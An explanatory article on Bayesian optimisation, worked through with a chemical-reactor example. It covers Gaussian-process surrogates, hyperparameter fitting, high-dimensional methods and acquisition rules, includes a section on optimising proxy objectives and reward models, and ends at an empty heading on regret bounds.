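# Bayesian optimisation and the risk of over-optimising an imperfect objective

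## Choosing actions with a model of an unknown objective

Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for finding the best option when each trial takes a lot of time or money and nobody has a formula for an option's result. The methods fit a probabilistic model to past trials, then use the model's predictions and the uncertainty in those predictions to choose the next trial. Chemists use Bayesian optimisation to tune reactions, engineers to design equipment, and machine-learning researchers to choose settings for training neural networks.

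Suppose a chemist wants the highest yield from a continuous-flow reactor. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) describes such a problem with six settings: temperature (0 to 150 °C), pressure (1 to 10 bar), catalyst loading, residence time (how long the mixture stays in the reactor, up to 180 minutes), pH, and the share of water in the solvent. If one run, with cleaning and analysis, takes a day, a grid with five values of each setting has 5⁶ = 15,625 points and would take about 43 years. Three values of each would still take 729 runs, or two years, and the best temperature may well lie between the grid lines. A grid also fixes every trial in advance, so the chemist would have to finish the low-temperature runs even after a string of poor results there.

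Gradient methods, which climb in the direction where the result rises fastest, have a different problem, because the reactor returns a yield but no slope. To estimate the slope, the chemist would have to nudge each of the six settings in turn, which takes seven runs, and if identical runs differ by a couple of percentage points, the effect of a small nudge disappears in the noise. *Chemputation and the Standardization of Chemical Informatics* reports that gradient-based and similar local methods were among the first that chemists used in self-optimising reactors, but that such noise can halt them far from the true optimum and that they do not suit processes with several peaks. *Breaking the Boundaries of Bayesian Optimization Utilizing Continuous Chemistry Digital Twins* reports that changing one factor at a time is inefficient and can also lead to false optimum conditions. For example, if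 a higher temperature raises the yield only when combined with a shorter residence time, each change looks bad when the chemist tries it alone.

In *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, Frazier (2018) says the Bayesian approach suits problems that typically have no more than about 20 continuous inputs and a budget of at most a few hundred evaluations. An evaluation is one trial that returns the score of one option, and the search tries to raise that score, which here is the yield. Each trial may take a lot of time or money, or use up the patience of a human subject who will answer only so many questions.

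### The loop

The chemist begins with a few runs spread across the allowed ranges. From then on the procedure repeats four steps.

1. Fit a surrogate to the results so far. A surrogate is a cheap model that predicts the result of an evaluation at any setting and, in Bayesian optimisation, how uncertain that prediction is. The usual choice is a Gaussian process.
2. Apply an acquisition rule, a formula that turns the surrogate's predictions and uncertainty into a rating for every candidate setting. The candidate with the highest rating is the next one to try.
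3. Evaluate: run the reactor at that setting and record the score.
4. Update: add the result to the data and go back to the fitting step, until the budget runs out.

At the end, the chemist reports either the best setting tried or the setting with the highest predicted score. The method solves one search problem by solving a new one at every step, which Garnett (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization*, concedes sounds absurd at first. It is practical because the new searches run over a formula that a computer can evaluate quickly and that usually has slopes to follow, while testing a setting in the lab takes a day.

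Experimental budgets can be very small. Schilter, Pacheco Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Bayesian optimization and automation to simultaneously optimize reaction conditions and routes*, reached conversion rates above 80% for four starting materials in 23 experiments, about 0.2% of the possible combinations. The result is useful, but it doesn't prove that the other 99.8% contained nothing better. *Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future* (2025) describes a game in which players had 20 "workdays" of five experiments each to maximise a reaction's yield. The Bayesian optimiser found the best conditions every time it played, while many human participants decided too early that they had found them. More recently, AI agents have begun to run such experiments. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) includes an operator's instructions to an agent that runs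 a flow-chemistry platform, which allow 20 experiments in all and let the agent decide how many to use as starting points.

### From beliefs to choices

"Bayesian" refers to how the surrogate handles uncertainty. Before any run, it represents uncertainty about the yield at a given setting as a probability distribution, called the prior. This is often a normal distribution, a bell curve defined by its mean and standard deviation, with 95% of the probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. When a result comes in, Bayes' theorem gives an updated distribution, the posterior, by multiplying the prior probability of each possible yield by the probability of seeing that result if that yield were the true one, then rescaling the products to sum to one. For example, if the prior has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 15 points, the measurement noise has a standard deviation of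 5 points, and a run returns 75%, the posterior has a mean of 73.5% and a standard deviation of 4.7 points. The posterior mean is close to the measurement because the measurement was much more precise than the prior.

A surrogate makes this update for all settings at once, assuming that similar settings give similar yields. A run at 80 °C therefore narrows the prediction considerably at 85 °C but hardly at all at 140 °C. Garnett shows that if the objective is assumed only to be continuous, any finite set of trials leaves gaps that could contain a peak of any height. So a search with few trials can succeed only if the prior is roughly right about how smooth the objective is.

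Better prior knowledge can shorten the search. On the six-setting problems above, *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* compared a standard optimisation package with a system that took its first guesses from a language model and refined them with a Gaussian process. The combined system matched or beat the package's final yield with substantially fewer evaluations. A language-model method without a calibrated surrogate started well but stalled far below the optimum. The test functions were synthetic and imitated well-known named reactions, which were probably in the language model's training data, so its first guesses may help less with an unfamiliar reaction.

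Choosing an action requires both a posterior and a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a value. The expected utility of an action is the average of these values, weighted by posterior probability, and Bayesian decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility. If the chemist must commit to one setting for production today and cares only about yield, the expected utility of a setting is its posterior mean, so the theory recommends the setting with the highest mean. A firm that fears a bad batch would use a different utility function and might choose a different setting.

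Picking the next trial is harder, because the result will inform every later choice. Suppose the posterior for setting A has a mean yield of 80% and a standard deviation of 2 points, and the posterior for setting B has a mean of 76% and a standard deviation of 8. A is better for immediate production, but as a trial, B has about a 13% chance of showing a yield above 85%, against less than 1% for A. Trying settings with high predicted scores, like A, is called exploitation, and trying settings with uncertain predictions, like B, is called exploration. Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, treat balancing the two as the central task in selecting the next observation. In a worked example of Garnett's with 19 evaluations, the search first exploited the neighbourhoods of the best early results, hit the optimum on the seventh evaluation,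 and used the last seven to cover neglected regions. Decision theory defines the optimal plan for a whole sequence of trials, but computing it is usually infeasible, so practical acquisition rules are approximations.

Regret measures how well such a search went by the value lost in choosing an option other than the best one. If the best attainable yield is 90% and three runs return 60%, 75% and 88%, the simple regret, which is the gap between the optimum and the best run, is 2 percentage points. The cumulative regret is the sum of the gaps for all the runs, 30 + 15 + 2 = 47 points. Simple regret is suitable when only the final recommendation matters, and cumulative regret when every trial has consequences, as when each run's product goes to a customer. The chemist cannot compute either one, because both require knowing the optimum, so they are used in mathematical analysis and in tests on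 known functions.

The ideas behind Bayesian optimisation predate the computers that made them practical. In papers of 1962 and 1964, Harold Kushner combined a Gaussian process model with rules for choosing the next observation, having dismissed the ideal plan as "virtually impossible to compute". Jonas Mockus developed the approach in the Soviet Union through the 1970s, though the acquisition rule often attributed to him was, according to Garnett's history, first published by his contemporary Šaltenis in 1971. Jones, Schonlau and Welch popularised the method in 1998 for slow computer simulations. Machine learning researchers took it up widely after Snoek and colleagues used it in 2012 to tune a neural network and got better results than careful tuning by hand.

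### Estimation error and specification error

So far the yield has stood for what the chemist wants, and it is rarely quite that. The goal might be a process that makes a pure product cheaply at full scale. The score is whatever number the analyser returns after a small run. A surrogate's prediction can therefore miss the goal in two ways, which add up:

predicted score − goal = (predicted score − true score) + (true score − goal)

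The estimation error is the difference between the surrogate's prediction and the true score, which is the average over many repeats when measurements are noisy. The specification error is the difference between the true score and the goal. Suppose the surrogate predicts 91% at some setting, but repeated runs there average 84%, and 6 of those 84 points come from a by-product that the detector cannot distinguish from the product. The estimation error is then 7 points and the specification error is 6.

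Fresh evaluations bring the prediction down towards 84%, but however many there are, they cannot bring it to 78%, because the same detector measures every run. The chemist needs a different measurement, or at least a reason to suspect the present one. Regret computed from the score does not reveal the problem either, because a search can reach zero regret at a setting that scores highest because it makes the most by-product. Goodhart's law is the name for the risk that optimising a measure makes it a worse guide to the goal.

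In *La Agente Óptima*, the operator asks the agent to optimise the yield and "a green metric of your choice", which the agent is to calculate from the conditions it proposes. The agent can calculate this metric exactly before the run, so the metric has no estimation error. Whether it tracks the environmental harm that the operator presumably cares about depends entirely on the formula the agent picks.

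Sorting an error into one kind or the other is not always so easy. Developers of language models train reward models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which output people prefer, and then optimise the language model against those predictions. A reward model is thus a surrogate for human judgement. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, keeps the two apart as the "proxy reward", which the model predicts, and the "golden reward", which stands for the human preference itself, and proves that overestimation by the proxy eats into the improvement in the golden reward. (A proxy, in general, is any function that someone optimises in place of the goal.)

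Whether the reward model's mistakes count as estimation error or specification error depends on what the developer can still measure. While people are available to compare new outputs, their judgement is the score, and the mistakes are estimation errors that more comparisons will reduce. Once the labelling budget is spent and only the reward model's output is available, that output becomes the score. Its difference from human judgement is then specification error, which further queries to the model do not reduce. Some specification error remains even while people can compare outputs, because what raters prefer at a glance may differ from what the developer wants, such as a correct answer.

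### Measuring optimisation pressure

How much harm either error does depends on how hard the search optimises the proxy. One measure of this is the number of candidates screened. The simplest case is best-of-n, which draws n candidates at random from a starting distribution and keeps the one that the proxy ranks highest. In Bayesian optimisation, the number screened can be far larger than the number evaluated, since choosing 20 days of runs may involve comparing the surrogate's predictions for a million candidate settings.

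The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a starting distribution p and a new distribution q, it is the average of the logarithm of q(x)/p(x) over options x drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used. Unlike a count of candidates, KL divergence also applies to reinforcement learning, which shifts a language model's outputs towards higher reward without choosing from a list of candidates.

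For best-of-n there is a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the highest-scoring of n candidates gives a KL divergence from the starting distribution of log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.4 nats for n = 10, about 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so screening ten times as many candidates adds a little over 2 nats. The formula can be derived by replacing each candidate's score with its rank within the starting distribution, a number u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n such numbers has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with a density of 1 at the start. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the winners, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u is −1/n.

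The derivation requires scores that vary continuously, without ties. Mroueh proves that the formula is exact when this holds and each option has its own score, and that it is an upper bound under weaker conditions. Many papers had still used it as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show how large the error can be, using a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns the good output almost every time, and raising n further barely changes the output distribution. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

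The formula's accuracy depends on how likely the same output is to turn up twice among the n draws. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no single output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 100 and δ of one in a million, this bound is about 0.02 nats. The formula should therefore be accurate for a model that writes whole paragraphs, but it can be badly wrong for one that answers yes or no.

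KL divergence also limits how much a search can gain. When the starting scores follow a normal distribution, no method can raise the average score by more than √(2·KL) standard deviations (Mroueh's bound). For the best of 100 candidates, the limit is about 2.7 standard deviations. It applies to the score that the search optimised, including the by-product.

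## Building the surrogate model

The chemist's surrogate, usually a Gaussian process, has to give realistic error bars after a handful of results. Garnett calls Gaussian processes the "overwhelming favorite" in the field. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 papers that tuned controllers and robots on real hardware, only one of which used a surrogate other than a Gaussian process.

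### A distribution over functions

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It extends the normal distribution from one unknown number to a whole unknown curve, such as the yield at every temperature, and each random draw from it is a complete curve. Before any run, the draws include every shape the chemist considers plausible. A noiseless result rules out all the curves that don't pass through it. At any temperature, the average of the remaining curves is the prediction and their spread is the uncertainty.

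The definition of a Gaussian process requires only that the scores at any finite list of settings follow a multivariate normal distribution, so a computer never has to handle whole curves. Two functions specify this distribution. The mean function m(x) gives the expected score at setting x before any data. It is usually a constant, and predictions far from every trial return to it. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the scores at two settings, which is how strongly they vary together. The kernel must be positive semidefinite, meaning that no weighted sum of scores can have a negative variance.

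The most common kernel is the squared exponential:

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here σ² is the signal variance, which sets how far scores range around the mean, and ℓ is the length scale, which sets how quickly scores change with x. Scores at inputs one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.01 at three length scales. With several inputs, each usually gets its own length scale, because a change of 10 °C is not comparable to a change of 10 pH units.

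The squared-exponential kernel assumes that the objective is extremely smooth, with derivatives of every order. As Frazier and Wang (2015) explain in *Bayesian optimization for materials design*, that may be inappropriate in many applications, and the Matérn kernels relax it through a parameter ν. The version with ν = 5/2 assumes two derivatives and no more:

k(x, x′) = σ² (1 + √5 r + 5r²/3) exp(−√5 r), where r = |x − x′|/ℓ

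As ν grows, the Matérn kernel approaches the squared exponential. Stenger and colleagues report that comparisons of the two on controller tuning have given ambiguous results, and they recommend either one as a starting point.

Suppose the chemist has run n trials with scores y. Let K be the n × n table of kernel values between the trials, and k(x) the list of kernel values between the trials and a new setting x. If the scores are noiseless, the posterior at x is normal, with mean and variance

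μ(x) = m(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

The mean starts from the prior guess and adds a weighted sum of the differences between the observed scores and the scores expected beforehand. Trials near x get more weight, and K⁻¹ corrects for overlap so that two nearly identical trials don't count twice. The variance formula does not contain y, so for a given kernel the error bars depend only on where the trials were. A surprising result leaves them as wide as an expected one. Results affect the error bars only when someone refits the kernel.

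When measurements have noise variance λ², K + λ²I replaces K in the formulas, where I is the identity matrix. The curve then no longer has to pass through the data. The variance s² describes uncertainty about the true score, and the chemist adds λ² to it to get the variance of a new measurement.

### A worked example with two trials

In this example, the surrogate has a prior mean of 0, a signal variance of 1 and a squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1. Two noiseless trials returned 0.5 at x = 0 and 1.0 at x = 2. The trials are two units apart, so their correlation is e⁻² ≈ 0.135.

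The point x = 1 has a correlation of e^(−1/2) = 0.607 with each trial, so by symmetry both get the same weight w. The weight must satisfy w + 0.135w = 0.607, which gives w = 0.534. The posterior is then

mean = 0.534 × 0.5 + 0.534 × 1.0 = 0.80

variance = 1 − (0.607 × 0.534 + 0.607 × 0.534) = 0.352

and the standard deviation is 0.59.

At x = 3, the correlations are 0.011 with the trial at 0 and 0.607 with the trial at 2. The weights satisfy w₁ + 0.135w₂ = 0.011 and 0.135w₁ + w₂ = 0.607, so w₁ = −0.072 and w₂ = 0.616. The posterior is

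mean = −0.072 × 0.5 + 0.616 × 1.0 = 0.58

variance = 1 − (0.011 × (−0.072) + 0.607 × 0.616) = 0.627

with a standard deviation of 0.79. The prediction has already moved a good part of the way back to the prior mean of 0, and by x = 100 it is 0 with a standard deviation of 1, as if nobody had run a trial.

The 95% interval at x = 1 runs from −0.36 to 1.96, so under the model the score there could be well above the best so far, a possibility that an acquisition rule will try to exploit. Switching to the Matérn kernel above, with the same length scale, would change the prediction at x = 1 to 0.69 with a standard deviation of 0.72. Measurement noise has a milder effect here. With a noise standard deviation of 0.2, the squared-exponential prediction would be 0.77 ± 0.61 at x = 1 and 0.96 ± 0.20 at x = 2, where the chemist measured 1.0.

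### Fitting the length scale, noise and variance

The example took the length scale as given. In practice, the chemist has to estimate it, along with the signal variance, the noise variance and the prior mean. These are the hyperparameters, and the standard method chooses the values that make the observed scores most probable. The quantity to maximise is the log marginal likelihood, "marginal" because it averages over all the curves that the prior allows:

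log p(y) = −½ (y − m)ᵀ (K + λ²I)⁻¹ (y − m) − ½ log|K + λ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term penalises scores that are surprising under the prior. The second penalises a prior that spreads its probability over many possible sets of scores, because it contains the determinant of the covariance matrix, which is large for such a prior. Frazier and Wang show that the best mean and overall variance can be calculated from formulas, while the length scales and the share of noise need a numerical search.

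With the two trials above and everything else fixed, a length scale of 4 beats a length scale of 1:

| Length scale | Prediction at x = 1 | Prediction at x = 3 | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 ± 0.59 | 0.58 ± 0.79 | −2.40 |
| 4 | 0.77 ± 0.04 | 1.14 ± 0.12 | −1.91 |

The longer length scale loses 0.26 on the first term but gains 0.75 on the second. This makes the scores about 1.6 times as probable under it, which is very weak evidence in its favour. Yet the standard deviation at x = 1 falls by a factor of 13. At x = 3, the model extends the upward trend to 1.14, higher than any observed score, with a 95% interval of 0.90 to 1.38. If the true score there were 0.58, as the shorter length scale predicts, it would be 4.6 standard deviations below the prediction. When the length scale is too long, the surrogate gives distant trials too much weight, so its error bars are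 too narrow around predictions that are really guesses.

This likelihood peaks at a length scale of about 3.8. But if the chemist also fits the mean and variance, the likelihood rises as the length scale shrinks towards zero, where a trial gives no information about any other setting. The fitted mean is then 0.75, and the two scores lie on opposite sides of it, as unrelated scores might. The same two scores can therefore support either a nearly flat curve or one whose values at different settings are unrelated, depending on what else the chemist estimates.

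Two trials are an extreme case, but Stenger and colleagues warn that maximum likelihood can do badly whenever data are scarce, and can return values that contradict engineering knowledge, such as an extremely small noise level. They recommend using a hyperprior, which is a probability distribution over the hyperparameters. The fit then maximises the likelihood multiplied by the hyperprior, which is called maximum a posteriori estimation. Hyperpriors can come from simple tests. For example, a chemist can roughly estimate the noise before the search begins by running the same starting conditions several times.

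Frazier also describes a fully Bayesian treatment, which averages the predictions over many plausible sets of hyperparameters instead of using one set. If the length scale could only be 1 or 4, and both were equally likely beforehand, averaging the two predictions weighted by likelihood would give 0.93 ± 0.57 at x = 3. That error bar is nearly five times as wide as the one from the better-fitting length scale alone. The method takes more computation, since each set of hyperparameters needs its own model.

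### Checking the predictions

The usual test of a fitted model is leave-one-out cross-validation. The chemist removes one trial, refits the surrogate to the others (hyperparameters included), predicts the missing score and then repeats this for every trial. Dividing each error by its predicted standard deviation gives a standardised residual:

zᵢ = (yᵢ − μ₋ᵢ) / s₋ᵢ

The subscript −i marks a prediction made without trial i. When measurements are noisy, the denominator becomes √(s₋ᵢ² + λ²), or √(s₋ᵢ² + λ²/r) if yᵢ is the average of r repeats. If the model is well calibrated, the residuals have a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1. A standard deviation of 2 would mean the error bars are half as wide as they should be.

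A related check is whether about 95% of the held-out scores fall inside their 95% intervals. Intervals that are far too wide are also a problem, because they give the search little guidance. If either check fails, Frazier and Wang suggest a different kernel or a transformation of the score. A logarithm or a square root can help when scores are never negative, and neither changes which setting is best.

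They also argue that for this purpose good error bars usually matter more than accurate predictions. Where the surrogate predicts badly but gives a wide error bar, the search can test settings there and correct the prediction. If the surrogate predicts a poor score for a near-optimal setting and gives a narrow error bar, the search may not test that setting within a reasonable time.

These checks are weak when trials are few. In the two-trial example, with the hyperparameters held fixed, the leave-one-out residuals are 0.4 and 0.9 for a length scale of 1, and −0.8 and 1.2 for a length scale of 4, so both models pass. With ten trials, a surrogate whose 95% intervals cover only 80% of scores would still have at most one score outside its intervals about 38% of the time, if the errors were independent. A search also tends to cluster its trials around good results, and a held-out trial with close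 neighbours is easy to predict. Good residuals there are weak evidence that the surrogate is accurate at distant settings, or for the few candidates it ranks highest.

The noise model assumes that noise has the same variance everywhere and that errors in different runs are independent. The second assumption fails in Frazier and Wang's example of material samples annealed together, because a drift in the oven's temperature affects all of them. Outliers are also a problem. A normal distribution makes them almost impossible, so the fitted curve bends to reach them. Stenger and colleagues describe surrogates that use the heavier-tailed Student's t-distribution instead, but this adds a hyperparameter to estimate from the same few trials.

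### Other surrogates

A Gaussian process works best with numerical inputs and modest amounts of data. Exact fitting takes time proportional to the cube of the number of trials, so doubling the data makes fitting take eight times as long. Fitting time doesn't matter for 20 reactor runs, but it is prohibitive for 20,000 simulated molecules.

A random forest can be used as the surrogate instead of a Gaussian process. It averages many decision trees, each of which divides the settings into regions and predicts a constant in each one. The spread of the trees' predictions serves as the uncertainty estimate. Stenger and colleagues note that forests handle categories and whole numbers without modification, scale better with the number of inputs, and are competitive with Gaussian processes on some problems. They suit a search over catalysts and solvents, where there is no meaningful halfway point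 between two options.

Random forests' error bars are less dependable away from the data. Suppose each tree in a forest trains on two draws, with replacement, from the two trials in the example. At x = 3, three quarters of the trees predict 1.0 and the rest predict 0.5, giving a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.22. The forest gives the same mean and standard deviation at x = 100, where the Gaussian process has gone back to 0 ± 1.

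An ensemble of neural networks works similarly. The developer trains several networks from different random starting weights, then uses the average of their predictions as the estimate and the spread as the uncertainty. Ensembles make sense when thousands of results already exist and the inputs are images or molecular structures, for which a simple measure of distance is hard to define. However, networks with the same design and training data can all make the same mistake, in which case the estimated uncertainty is too small.

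Bayesian neural networks put a probability distribution on the network's weights and update it with data. This is closer in approach to a Gaussian process but requires heavy approximation. Stenger and colleagues call the results promising for tasks with complex correlations between inputs. The evidence is weaker for ordinary continuous problems. *BO-Arena* (Doumont, Christie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of methods for problems with many inputs, finds no compelling evidence that Bayesian neural networks or other complex surrogates beat a well-implemented Gaussian process. A 2024 study found infinitely wide Bayesian networks particularly promising in high dimensions, but it predated the best current Gaussian process method. In *BO-Arena*, that method did at least as well as those networks on all six main problems, and sometimes considerably better. Other comparisons favourable to Bayesian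 networks left that method out or used a version that differed from the original.

### Many dimensions

Frazier's limit of about 20 inputs arises because random settings get farther apart as inputs are added. If every input runs from 0 to 1, the average squared distance between two random settings is D/6, where D is the number of inputs. With a squared-exponential kernel and a length scale of 0.5, two settings at that distance have a correlation of 0.135 when D = 6 and 0.0003 when D = 24. In the second case, each trial carries almost no information about the rest of the space. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, calculate that even 5,000 trials in 24 dimensions are practically independent under such a model.

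For years, researchers responded by assuming some special structure. Some methods suppose that only a few inputs matter, or that the objective is a sum of simpler functions, and others search only a small region at a time. Hvarfner and colleagues argue that the real obstacle was the assumed complexity of the objective, which common settings made far too high by favouring short length scales. Their remedy is a hyperprior that grows with the square root of the dimension:

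log ℓ ~ Normal(√2 + ½ log D, standard deviation √3)

The prior's most likely length scale is about 0.5 for 6 inputs and 16 for 6,392. Typical settings lie further apart when there are more inputs, and the length scale grows at the rate that keeps the correlation between them the same. The prior therefore favours models in which each input has only a small influence, although the data can still shorten the length scale of an input that turns out to matter.

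With this change and a fixed signal variance, the otherwise standard method clearly beat the specialised ones on several realistic tasks, including controlling a simulated humanoid with 6,392 parameters. But SAASBO, a method that assumes few inputs matter, did better on a 124-input car-design problem and was best on average on synthetic functions that fit this assumption. Hvarfner and colleagues still expect tailored methods to do better when the user knows that their assumptions hold.

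Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, trace many earlier failures to the fitting software. Numerical fitting adjusts the length scale by following the slope of the likelihood, and in high dimensions a short starting value makes that slope vanish. In a 1,000-dimensional test, the length scale stayed at its starting value of 0.69. They report that plain maximum likelihood, without a hyperprior, matches the best methods when fitting starts from longer values. They also present evidence that at around 1,000 dimensions good results come from searching close to the best points found so far, rather than from an accurate surrogate.

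Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, used a kernel that permits only linear functions. Without modification, this kernel performs very badly because the model's prediction and uncertainty both grow towards the edge of the search space, so the search only tries points there. After mapping the inputs onto the surface of a sphere, which has no edge, they matched or exceeded the best existing methods on problems with 60 to more than 6,000 inputs. Fitting the linear model also takes time proportional to the number of trials rather than to its cube, which is a large advantage on molecular problems with over 20,000 observations.

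A walking humanoid's performance is unlikely to be linear in its 6,392 parameters, even when these are mapped onto a sphere. With 1,000 trials there are fewer results than slopes to estimate, so the surrogate can indicate a direction of improvement without describing the objective well. The *BO-Arena* results are only partly consistent with this. Switching off local sampling in Hvarfner and colleagues' method did not change its performance in those tests, which is evidence against explicit local search being the reason for its success. But an acquisition rule can favour settings near the current best even without local sampling.

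The ranking of methods also depends on the test problems. In *BO-Arena*, the methods ranked in almost the same order on six common tasks, but a different method won by a wide margin on each of three synthetic functions. These comparisons also rank methods by the best score found, usually after 1,000 evaluations, and a surrogate can do well on that measure even if its error bars are badly wrong. A chemist with 50 inputs and a few hundred runs therefore has good reason to try a Gaussian process with long length scales, but would still need to check its error bars before relying on a predicted yield.

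## Choosing what to evaluate next

In the two-trial example, the chemist measured 0.5 at x = 0 and 1.0 at x = 2, and can afford one more run. The surrogate predicts 0.80 ± 0.59 at x = 1 and 0.58 ± 0.79 at x = 3. The prediction is better at x = 1 but more uncertain at x = 3. Which of these two settings to try depends on which of the common acquisition rules the chemist uses.

### Expected improvement

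Expected improvement is the most widely used rule. Frazier derives it from a thought experiment in which the chemist has one noiseless trial left and must then report a setting that has actually been tested. Let f* be the best score so far. A trial at x raises the best score by f(x) − f* if that is positive, and by nothing otherwise. Expected improvement is the average of this gain under the posterior:

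EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f*, 0)]

The posterior at x is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, so f(x) = μ + sZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. With Δ = μ − f*, the trial beats the best score when Z is above −Δ/s, which gives

EI(x) = ∫ (Δ + sz) φ(z) dz, for z from −Δ/s to infinity

where φ is the standard normal density. The first term integrates to Δ times the probability that Z exceeds −Δ/s. This probability is Φ(Δ/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the second term, the derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z), so the integral of zφ(z) is φ(Δ/s). Adding the two gives the formula that optimisation software uses:

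EI(x) = Δ Φ(Δ/s) + s φ(Δ/s)

In the example f* = 1.0, so Δ is −0.199 at x = 1 and −0.420 at x = 3. The two ratings are

x = 1: −0.0733 + 0.2238 = 0.1505

x = 3: −0.1251 + 0.2745 = 0.1494

Both predictions are below the best score, yet both settings have a positive rating because this rule does not penalise a bad result. After a bad result, the chemist would still report x = 2. Expected improvement is higher at x = 1, but the difference is too small to matter.

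### Probability of improvement and upper confidence bounds

An older rule uses only the chance of beating the best score:

PI(x) = P(f(x) > f*) = Φ(Δ/s)

The chance of an improvement is 37% at x = 1 and 30% at x = 3. The rule ignores the size of the gain, so it can favour trials that offer very little. If the chemist could choose any x, the rule would place the next trial just to the left of x = 2, where the chance of an improvement is about 54% but the gain would be tiny. At x = 1.99, the expected improvement is only 0.004. The usual remedy is to require a minimum gain by replacing f* with a higher target. With a target of 2.0, x = 3 now ranks above x = 1, with a 3.6% chance of reaching the target against 2.2%.

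The upper confidence bound rule rates each setting by an optimistic estimate of its score:

UCB(x) = μ(x) + √β s(x)

The multiplier √β sets how much uncertainty raises a setting's bound. With a multiplier of 2, the bound is 1.99 at x = 1 and 2.16 at x = 3, so this rule favours x = 3. At x = 100, where the data give no information and the surrogate predicts 0 ± 1, the bound is 2, slightly higher than at x = 1.

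The rules disagree because they give different weight to very high scores. The setting x = 1 is more likely than x = 3 to exceed any target up to 1.46, while x = 3 is more likely to exceed any higher target. Expected improvement is the sum (strictly, the integral) of these chances over all targets above 1.0, so the advantage of x = 1 at lower targets and that of x = 3 at higher ones nearly cancel. An upper bound of two standard deviations is the score that a setting has only a 2.3% chance of exceeding, and this score is higher for x = 3. With a multiplier below 1.11, the upper-bound rule would also choose x = 1.

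### Rules that consider the whole curve

The rules above score each setting separately. But a trial at one setting also changes the predictions for the rest, and three other rules account for this by using the joint posterior over all settings.

Thompson sampling draws one complete curve at random from the posterior, finds its highest point and evaluates there. Each setting's chance of selection equals its posterior probability of being the best. If the chemist can choose only among x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the rule picks x = 1 about 34% of the time and x = 3 about 27%. The other 39% of the time it picks x = 2, which wastes a run if measurements are noiseless.

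The knowledge gradient drops the requirement to report a tested setting. The chemist may report whichever setting has the highest posterior mean, and the rule asks how much one more trial at x would raise that highest mean on average:

KG(x) = E[max μₙ₊₁ − max μₙ | next trial at x]

Here μₙ is the posterior mean after n trials. The expected increase in the highest mean generally has no simple formula, so the software estimates it by simulation. It draws a possible result at x, updates the surrogate as if that result had occurred, finds the new highest mean, and averages the increase over many draws.

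In the example, the knowledge gradient over the same four settings is 0.166 at x = 1 and 0.178 at x = 3, which reverses their order under expected improvement. The extra value comes from what the chemist would learn from a bad result. A very low score at x = 3 would mean that the curve falls steeply through 1.0 at x = 2, so a smooth curve would probably be higher at x = 1. If the run at x = 3 returned less than −0.06, the prediction at x = 1 would rise above 1.0, and the chemist would report x = 1 without testing it.

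Entropy search values information about where the optimum is. Let p(x*) be the posterior probability that each setting is the best. Its entropy H, the average of −log p, is large when many settings are still in contention and zero when the optimum is certain. The rule picks the trial that should reduce it most:

ES(x) = H[p(x*)] − E[H[p(x* | f(x))]]

The entropy in the four-setting example is 1.09 nats, and one trial should remove about 0.59 of it at x = 1 and about 0.55 at x = 3. Predictive entropy search computes the same quantity by measuring how much knowing the optimum's location would reduce uncertainty about f(x). The two versions would agree if computed exactly, but in practice they use different approximations and can choose different trials.

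| Rule | What it asks about a trial | x = 1 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement | How much will it raise the best score, on average? | 0.150 | 0.149 |
| Probability of improvement | How likely is it to beat the best score? | 37% | 30% |
| Upper confidence bound, multiplier 2 | How good could the score plausibly be? | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Thompson sampling | Is this the peak of a randomly drawn plausible curve? | 34% | 27% |
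| Knowledge gradient | How much will it improve the final recommendation? | 0.166 | 0.178 |
| Entropy search | How much will it reveal about the optimum's location? | 0.59 | 0.55 |

According to Frazier, the knowledge gradient has only a small advantage over expected improvement on standard noiseless problems. The advantage is larger when a trial is useful mostly for what it reveals about other settings. For example, an engineer might be able to test a wing design on either an accurate simulator or a faster, cruder one. A run on the crude simulator can never raise the best accurate score, so its expected improvement is zero, but the knowledge gradient and entropy search can assign it a positive value.

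All these rules plan only one trial ahead. For some special problems, researchers can compute the best plan for the whole sequence, and Frazier cites experiments in which the knowledge gradient's performance was within 98% of that plan's. On general problems, the error and extra computation of approximate long-range plans have often outweighed their benefit.

The choice of rule may also matter less than the fit of the surrogate. The two trials are slightly stronger evidence for a length scale of 4 than for 1. With a length scale of 4, expected improvement is 0.150 at x = 3 and about one billionth at x = 1.

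### What the regret bound guarantees

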